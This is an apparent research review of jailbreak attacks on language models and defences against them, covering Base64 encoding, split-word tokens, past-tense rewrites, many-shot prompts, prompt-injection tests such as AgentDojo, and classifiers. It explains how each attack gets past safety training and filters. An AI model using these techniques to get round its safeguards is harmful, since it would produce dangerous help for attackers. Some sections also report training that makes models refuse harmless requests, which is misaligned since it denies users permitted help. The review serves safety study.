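In pretraining, a model learns to read text in many forms, including foreign languages, misspellings and computer encodings. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. Some harmful requests therefore take a form that the model understands but never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this failure mismatched generalisation and distinguished it from competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe.

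### Two causes of jailbreaks

The main example of mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken* uses Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read it in pretraining. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% without the encoding. For Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the figures were 38% and 0%. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies already knew about the subject matter and only the form of the requests was new.

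The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of the Base64-encoded requests, mostly because it could not decode them. GPT-4 could decode Base64 but had not learned to refuse requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated competing objectives by telling the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to use the phrase, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow. Like a prefill attack, this exploits the fact that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, but the attacker only has to write a message. Another attack told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals.

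The researchers tested whether these instructions mattered by changing them. Replacing the phrase of agreement with a plain greeting cut GPT-4's compliance from 22% to 6%, and reversing the rules about refusals cut it from 25% to zero. With only 32 requests, the first drop (from seven to two) could be chance, though the second (from eight to none) is less likely to be.

The researchers could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained these models, so they could only confirm their explanation indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as not well enough understood.

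### A patch for role play

Claude v1.3 provides an early example of a patch that covered a whole class of attack. Anthropic appears to have trained the model to refuse harmful role play. One popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format.

The training gave little protection against anything else. At least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude succeeded for each of the 32 requests. The success rate was 99% on 317 further requests, which the researchers did not look at until they had finished designing the attacks.

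The best attacks combined several techniques. One combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, far more than any of its techniques did alone. Developers can't train against every combination, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques one at a time and still fail when an attacker combines them.

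Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not solve mismatched generalisation or competing objectives. The Base64 example supports this claim for mismatched generalisation, since a more capable model can read more kinds of text that its safety training missed. They trace competing objectives to the training objective, which rewards safety but also includes terms, such as the KL penalty, that keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. This argument seems weaker, because a developer can give safety more weight in that trade-off.

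*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* also calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

### Words split into unfamiliar tokens

Small changes in spelling can have the same effect as an encoding. A common word is usually a single token, but a stray space or a swapped letter can break it into several rarer ones, even though people can still read the word easily. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, argue that such splits defeat safety training because the training examples contain almost none of them.

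They measured how inclined a model is to refuse by comparing scores for the first token of its answer:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{r \in R} s(r) - \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

Here s is a token's score before the softmax, R is a set of tokens that often begin refusals, such as "Sorry", and A is a set of tokens that often begin agreement, such as "Sure". A positive gap means the model leans towards refusing.

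The researchers gave five open models 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A program added spaces inside the words of each request where they lowered the gap most. In each model, the gap turned negative for 80% to 100% of the requests the model had been inclined to refuse.

A negative gap did not always lead to a harmful answer. Another model judged 167 of the resulting answers and rated 18% as harmful, 30% as partly harmful and 52% as not harmful. Li and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 48% were genuinely harmful, although most of those were rated only partly harmful.

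The program also searched directly for spaces that lowered the gap, so its success does not show that splitting words was the cause. In one control, unusual characters that added tokens without splitting the dangerous words had less than half the effect on the gap. Another control was an attack that altered just one word at a time, up to 200 times per request. In all six models tested, altering a safety-related word got past refusals 16 to 28 percentage points more often than altering a neutral word. By the stricter measure of whether the answer was harmful, the difference held in four models.

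### Why the model does not refuse

Alignment created nearly all of the tendency to refuse. Li and colleagues measured the gap in three base models and their aligned versions to test whether it arose because unfamiliar tokens carry less meaning after pretraining. On ordinary text, the average gap was between 1.6 and 2.6 in the base models and between 9.0 and 15.7 in the aligned ones. Putting the aligned model's chat layout around the prompts made no difference for two of the base models and lowered the gap for the third.

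The controls show where the tendency to refuse comes from, but not why it fails on split words, so they don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining is not the cause. If pretraining gave the model a poor representation of those words, a refusal that depends on recognising them would fail.

The team's comprehension test leaves the same doubt. The models identified between 30% and 60% of 20 split words from a short sentence that gave no other clue. This is good evidence that they can often read such words, but they still missed at least 40% of them. In a full request, the surrounding words would presumably help.

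The most direct evidence about training comes from a scan of 30,000 examples in three public safety datasets, which found no deliberately altered prompts. The researchers tested the scanner by planting altered prompts. It detected at least 99% of those with swapped letters or mixed capitals and all of those with ten or more added spaces, but only 53% of those with six added spaces and 30% of those with three. One of the paper's successful examples used eight added spaces. The scan could have missed some lightly altered text, and the companies that trained these models may have used other data.

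The researchers also tried to find where in the network the damage occurs. In all five models, the layers that contribute most to a refusal are in roughly the last third. When the researchers copied activations from the original prompt into the model as it processed the altered one, the refusal partly returned. In four of the models, this worked best at a layer before the ones that produce the refusal, so the altered text probably disrupts the processing before it reaches them. With only 20 prompts per model, the estimates are too uncertain to say exactly where.

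### Training on split words

If missing examples cause the problem, adding them should fix it. Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of the models, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. In the versions in the table, half of the harmful training prompts had altered spelling or spacing. The attack made up to 200 random changes to each request. False refusals were measured on harmless questions from XSTest.

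| Model | Further training | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 29.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 35.0% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 28.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Supervised | 1.5% | 66.8% |
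| Gemma 3 4B | DPO | 18.0% | 5.6% |

Supervised training nearly stopped the attack on Gemma, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless questions. Mistral had the same problem. Before supervised training, the space-adding program could turn the gap negative on 94.0% of the harmful prompts that Mistral at first refused, and afterwards on 22.0%. On harmless questions the figure fell even further, from 95.5% to 4.0%. The model had become more inclined to refuse in general, rather than learning to recognise dangerous words in pieces.

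DPO avoided that side effect but did not reliably stop the attack. Its best result was on Mistral, and when the team repeated that training four times with fewer examples, the attack's success rate ranged from 20% to 37%. The judges' estimates could also differ by up to 18 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

These results do not rule out fixing the problem with training, because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in each model. They suggest that the missing examples are necessary but not sufficient. Letting the model reason before it answered worked better in one test, lowering attack success on Qwen 3 4B from 5.5% to 1.5%. Correcting the text before the model reads it restored 60% to 100% of refusals for swapped letters and capitals, but in four of the five models it restored none for spaces inside words.

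### Requests in the past tense

A request can fall outside safety training even when every word in it is ordinary. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

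GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the rewritten ones. Part of that increase comes from allowing 20 attempts, but a single rewrite succeeded 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, and Llama 3 8B from 0% to 27%. These figures use GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, success rates were lower for every model, and GPT-4o's was 65%.

Rewriting the requests in the future tense worked less often than rewriting them in the past tense, succeeding 61% of the time on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about the past as history and so as less dangerous.

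The study also included R2D2, a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist adversarial suffixes. Past-tense requests succeeded on it 98% of the time. Similarly, suffixes designed on another model succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on OpenAI's later model, GPT-4o. Past-tense requests, however, succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Past-tense requests still succeeded 78% of the time on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, though its answers often contained less useful detail. A separate input filter blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures can't be used to predict how current models would respond.

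### The price of closing the gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests. To limit false refusals, they added different amounts of ordinary conversation to the training data, and they measured how often the model refused 100 harmless requests about similar subjects.

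| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples was enough to close the gap, and the fix also worked on requests that the model had not seen in training. That is much stronger evidence of generalisation than blocking the same 50 requests would have been. However, zero successful attacks in 50 test requests is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

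Raising the share of refusals in the training mix from 2% to 5% stopped the attacks that still succeeded, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 22%. The model trained on the 2% mix did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B without this training, which had a 27% attack success rate and refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve the trade-off.

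They do not report whether the trained model also resisted the future tense or any other rewording, so the experiment shows only that the training generalised to new subjects in the same form. They note that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages, and suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but not in different tenses. They did not measure those representations, so this remains a guess.

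### Many-shot jailbreaking

Short safety examples are especially unlikely to cover many-shot jailbreaking. In this attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real question. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that on some tasks the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. On tests of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, which came from four developers.

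The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that performance on harmless tasks improves with more examples in the same way. Developers therefore can't simply remove in-context learning to stop the attack.

Anil and colleagues measured resistance as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, averaged over many questions. A lower value means a more effective attack. With n examples in the prompt, it followed a power law:

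$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n)] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

C sets the starting level, α determines how fast resistance falls as examples accumulate, and K is a floor that it approaches in very long prompts. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\log(\text{resistance}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This line has intercept log C and slope −α. A patch that raises the intercept makes short attacks less likely to work. To stop the attack at every length, a patch would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

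Ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. Training aimed at the attack gave the same result. The team trained models on attacks of up to ten examples paired with harmless answers, then tested the models that had supervised training on attacks of up to 30 examples. These models were more resistant at first, but as examples were added, their resistance fell about as fast as before.

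Suppose that K is zero and α is 0.5, so that resistance is C divided by the square root of n. If C is 20, then 100 examples reduce resistance to 2, or a probability of about 14% for that particular answer. A patch that quadruples C to 80 raises the resistance at 100 examples to 8, or a probability of about 0.03%. But the attacker can bring it back down to 2 with 1,600 examples, because the square root of 1,600 is 40. With C quadrupled, the attacker needs 16 times as many examples to reach any given resistance.

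In general, multiplying C by f multiplies the number of examples required by f<sup>1/α</sup>. If α were 0.25, a patch that quadrupled C would multiply that number by 256. That could be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but the patch would become less useful whenever the developer extended the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process.

Attackers can also lower the intercept again. Adding the instruction to begin with a phrase of agreement, which exploits competing objectives, made the attack more effective at every length tested. Changing the labels for the two speakers moved the intercept but hardly affected the slope, so a filter for the usual labels would only delay an attacker. The examples did not need to cover the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger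 exponents, so they learned the harmful pattern faster.

A warning placed before and after the prompt worked better than any of the training. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not test how the warning affected responses to harmless requests, or whether an attacker could write a prompt to counteract it.

### Whether training can change the exponent

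A later experiment contradicts the finding about the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and attacks that ended with a safe answer.

This time the line became much flatter, and on three of the four test sets, resistance no longer fell as the number of examples grew. Two of those three sets contained harmful questions from sources not used in training. With 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the trained model replied acceptably 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the original model.

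The side effects were small. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before and was just as good at learning a new task from examples. But in long harmless conversations, two AI judges more often rated the original model's replies as better.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the variety of their training examples. In half the attacks, they replaced the usual markers for user and assistant turns with invented ones. They report that without the invented markers, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set.

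The length of the training attacks may matter at least as much. The 2024 study trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested supervised training on attacks of up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and tested on no more than 48, so their model never faced an attack longer than those it had trained on. On the fourth test set, resistance still declined slowly, and they estimate that attacks would begin to work at about 256 examples. The result is good evidence that training can flatten the line within the lengths it covers. Attacking a model with 500 examples after training it on 50 would be a much better test of whether training also works on longer attacks, but nobody seems to have published one.

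These lines may also be unreliable far beyond the data. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found another power law for attacks that try many random variations of a request. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), such measurements follow the law up to a certain number of attempts, then depart from it as the hardest request in the dataset begins to dominate the average. Many-shot attacks work differently, but their power law was also fitted to averages over a limited range.

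### How many patches are needed

How much work developers face depends on how many attacks each patch stops. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) makes this precise by dividing the possible attacks into patch regions, which are families of attacks that a single patch can stop.

Suppose there are N attacks, and each round of testing draws one of them at random, with equal probability. If a patch stops only the attack that testers have just found, then when k attacks remain, the chance of drawing one of them is k/N and the average wait is N/k rounds. Adding up the waits gives the expected total:

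$$N\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If there are 1,000 attacks, finding them all takes about 7,500 draws. The last ten take about 2,900 of those draws, because most late draws turn up attacks that developers have already patched.

If the same 1,000 attacks fall into ten equal families, and one patch clears a whole family, the same calculation with N = 10 gives about 29 draws to clear them all.

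The model assumes that testing has some chance of finding every open family, that each discovery leads to a repair that works, and that later updates do not undo the repair. The figure of 29 also assumes that the families are equal in size. If one family contained only one of the 1,000 attacks, finding that attack would take 1,000 draws on average. Imperfect patches have a smaller effect. If each patch had an independent 50% chance of clearing its family, the expected total would double to about 59.

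The past-tense repair comes closest to the favourable extreme, since one set of examples stopped the attack on nearly all of the new requests. Claude's role-play patch also stopped most of one family of attacks, but it left many others open. Combined attacks could be close to the unfavourable extreme. Ten techniques can form 1,023 combinations, counting each technique on its own. Ten patches cover all of them if each patch still works when an attacker adds other techniques, but developers need 1,023 patches if every combination requires its own.

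Many-shot attacks don't fit either calculation, because a longer context window makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the set of attacks keeps growing, developers can eventually patch any particular attack and still always have others unpatched. A patch that raises only the intercept leaves developers in that position.

The assumption that repairs last is also doubtful for language models. Fifty steps of further training on harmless data undid most of the protection that deep alignment had given Gemma 2.

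Supervised training nearly stopped the split-word attack on Gemma 3, but Gemma 3 then refused two thirds of the harmless questions. The training still counts as a success in Majumdar and Chavan's model, which treats an attack as covered once it no longer works and has no penalty for refusing harmless requests.

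## Broad defences and how they fare against attackers who adapt

Patching attacks one family at a time leaves a model exposed to families that nobody has found yet, so developers have tried to build broad defences that would stop new attacks too. Some check the prompt before the model reads it, some change the model's activations through further training, and some use a separate classifier to check the conversation. Developers usually report very low attack success rates for these defences, but mostly from tests on fixed sets of known attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works, is a much harder test.

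### Checks on the input

Several input checks take advantage of how fragile adversarial suffixes are. These strings of tokens often stop working if a few characters change. A check called SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, has the model answer them all and follows the majority. Let α be the probability that the changes break the attack in any one copy. The probability that they break it in at least half of N copies is

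$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If each randomly altered copy of a prompt independently has probability α of defeating an attack, the chance that at least half of ten copies defeat it is over 99% when α is 0.8 but only about 0.2% when α is 0.1. The SmoothLLM paper reports that changing 10% of the characters cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes to below 1%.

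Another defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes more and more tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the attack is a harmful request plus a short suffix, one of these versions is the request alone, so the filter catches the attack at least as often as it catches harmful requests without a suffix. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model predicts very poorly, and most adversarial suffixes are hard to predict.

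None of these defences helps much against a harmful request written as fluent prose, such as a scene in a story. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that the harmful content is then the meaning of the whole prompt. There is no suffix to delete, and changing a few characters leaves the meaning intact. Semantic Smoothing has a model paraphrase the prompt, and Self-Denoised Smoothing has a model fill in words that the software has hidden, but a faithful rewrite keeps the harmful request too.

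The team's audit, published in August 2026, tested 100 single-message jailbreaks from public sources on six open models. The table gives the attack success rates averaged across the models, and the rates for the only two that complied with any of the attacks when undefended.

| Input check | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
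| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

These checks gave no consistent protection. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10% or up to 50% of the prompt, and the perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 tests.

Pratap and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that defences can make a model less safe, since 11 of the 30 attack success rates were higher with a check than without one. The perplexity filter can only block prompts, so it can't have caused the rise from 0% to 5% on a third model, Gemma 4. Changes of a few percentage points are probably noise. The largest rise, for SmoothLLM on Phi-4, had a p-value of about 0.03, and 30 comparisons would produce one or two results like that by chance.

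### Rapid response

Developers who use rapid response expect that some new attacks will succeed and try to learn as much as possible from each one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six families of attack, including many-shot prompts, encoded requests and conversations that escalate slowly. They took one successful example from each family and had a language model attempt 1,000 variations on each, aimed at different harmful goals. They then trained an input filter on these variations and on harmless prompts.

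The filter also blocked most unseen variants of the attacks, though it was less effective against them. Averaged over GPT-4o and two open models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks like the ones it had seen, and by 93.6% on variants such as requests in a different code or many-shot prompts with more examples. If 40% of attacks of each kind had succeeded without the filter, about 0.2% of the familiar ones and 2.6% of the variants would still succeed with it.

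Most of the improvement came from the generated variations. A filter trained only on copies of the original examples let 12% of attacks succeed, compared with 1.3% for one trained on the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, a more elaborate version of OpenAI's repetition filters. These worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on variants.

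However, the filter was trained on an example from every family in the test. The 93.6% shows that the patch generalises within a family, which is a condition for quick patching in Majumdar and Chavan's model. It doesn't show whether the patch would work on a seventh family. Training on five families and attacking with the sixth would have tested whether the patch generalises to a new family.

The filter caused very few extra refusals on a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. But it was trained partly on harmless prompts from the same collection, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, so it might refuse more often on other conversations. They also acknowledge that attackers who knew how the system responded might exploit it, and they did not test it against such attackers. Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing an attack before it does much damage, so it may come too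 late if a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Training that changes internal representations

Circuit breakers are a defence that trains the model further, pushing its activations for harmful text away from their original values so that it can no longer produce a coherent harmful answer. The training keeps activations for harmless text close to where they were. An attacker who disguises the prompt still needs the model to write the harmful answer, so the defence should in principle also work against attacks not used in training.

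Latent adversarial training alters a model's activations to make it behave as badly as possible, and trains it to behave well anyway. Any attack in words must also work by changing activations, so a model that resists these alterations might resist attacks that nobody has written yet.

Circuit breakers have done badly against determined attackers. According to Peng and colleagues, people publicly broke the method within hours of its release. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported a 100% attack success rate against it on the HarmBench requests.

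Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept searching for new attacks as the model learned, and only against the kind of attack used. Latent adversarial training searches in this way, so it may hold up better. But it searches for changes to the model's activations, while attackers search for text, and Nasr and colleagues did not test it.

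### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Circuit breakers were one of 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose lead authors had also worked on the ChatGPT extraction attack. The team used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones most likely to succeed against each defence:

- a program that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens
- a language model that proposes prompts and improves through reinforcement learning
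- an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revises the most promising prompts
- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective passage that a program has optimised. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters.

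The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret word to repeat and flags any input that stops that model from repeating it. MELON runs the task again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still takes the same actions, they probably came from instructions hidden in the data.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model handles messages, travel bookings and office work while an outsider inserts text to redirect it. For the seven that can be added to an existing model, the table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the evolutionary search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed under each defence.

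| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
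| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The five defences not in the table also failed. Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against StruQ every time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

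The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test that used only this attack would have given a perfect score to a defence that did nothing. With the adaptive search, 75% of attacks on the undefended model succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that most of the defences are completely broken and that the prompting defences add no protection. That is fair for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47% and PIGuard cut it to 49%. The team expects a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini as well. On Gemini, PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but it also stopped the model from completing nearly half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

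People did better than the search. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

This is strong evidence about prompt injection, but only RPO and circuit breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The study also left out defences in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that text can't change the plan. The team skipped them because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, but they are close to David C's recommendation to limit what the system can do instead of trying to recognise every attack.

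### Attackers with smaller budgets

Real attackers may not have this much time, computing power or feedback. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave theirs plenty, to test whether each defence works rather than how many resources it takes to break. They argue that a defence that a group of GPUs can beat in a day is not secure in the way good cryptography is.

Their figures suggest that attackers often did not need a large budget. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the searches that failed after 800 queries, so they understate the difficulty, especially for the stronger defences. The reinforcement-learning attacks were more demanding because they required 160 tries at each task and training a language model.

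The competition gives the objection more support. In the MELON scenario, 11.1% of entries succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning on), and 0.4% succeeded when MELON was running. If every entry had the same independent chance of success, someone with 20 tries would succeed about 90% of the time without MELON and 8% of the time with it. That difference would matter a lot if the provider suspended accounts after a few suspicious attempts.

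Attempts aren't independent, though, because attackers learn from their failures and can share a prompt that works. A defence that adds a few dozen queries to an attack may put off a curious user, but someone who wants help with a weapon will probably keep trying. MELON also made no clear difference on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, where attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time without it and 2.4% with it.

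### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly for that threat, and tests them on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers write a constitution that defines which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable, then use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the constitution and generating more examples.

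Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None found one, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

A public test followed in February 2025. The Decoder (2025) quotes Jan Leike of Anthropic as saying that someone passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of combined effort, though without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a universal jailbreak was found in the company's bounty programme. The first version of the classifiers also required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

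Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless text, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. The gap suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

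Anthropic's researchers therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, they had a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the latest version, the first check is a linear probe on the model's activations, similar to the one in Any-Depth Alignment. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines their scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

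The training examples label whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may start harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving the opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each position t:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here z̄<sub>t</sub> is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, and τ, which controls how much extra weight high scores get, is set to 1. If the score is −4 at one position and 2 at another, those positions get about 0.25% and 99.75% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty during training. In a harmless conversation, any high score gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

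The table compares four versions on eight target questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an undefended model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
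| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is impressive, but the evidence that the latest version is the most robust is weaker than it looks. At the first system's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems' counts are too close to rank them. The systems also protected different Claude models in the tests, and the bounty's questions and rewards changed partway through.

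Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the latest version in about 1,736 hours. Bounty participants didn't find one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also used an automated method to find universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. These jailbreaks worked on questions about biological misuse that the search had not used.

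These classifiers still have a better record than the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where the median successful search needed fewer than 120 queries. They cover many kinds of attack because they detect harmful outcomes, but they are limited to the outcomes described in their constitution. A classifier for weapons questions would not be designed to stop a model from reciting a novel or encouraging a distressed user to withdraw from friends.

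### Combining defences

Several defences together might miss fewer attacks than any one alone. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations of defences against five attacks they had selected as representative. The table shows how much their three recommended combinations reduced the attack success rate on two newer models. It also shows false refusals on XSTest, where neither model refused anything without the added defences.

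| Combination | Reduction, GPT-5.4-mini | Reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two small input filters | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

Combining input and output filters stopped more attacks than using either alone, but the filters tended to miss some of the same attacks. In the original tests on two older models, a pair of input filters cut successful attacks by 82.3% and a pair of output filters cut them by 83.7%. If the two pairs had failed independently, about 2.9% of the successful attacks would have remained with both in use, but 5.4% did. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and their separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers,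 which is probably why that combination worked so well.

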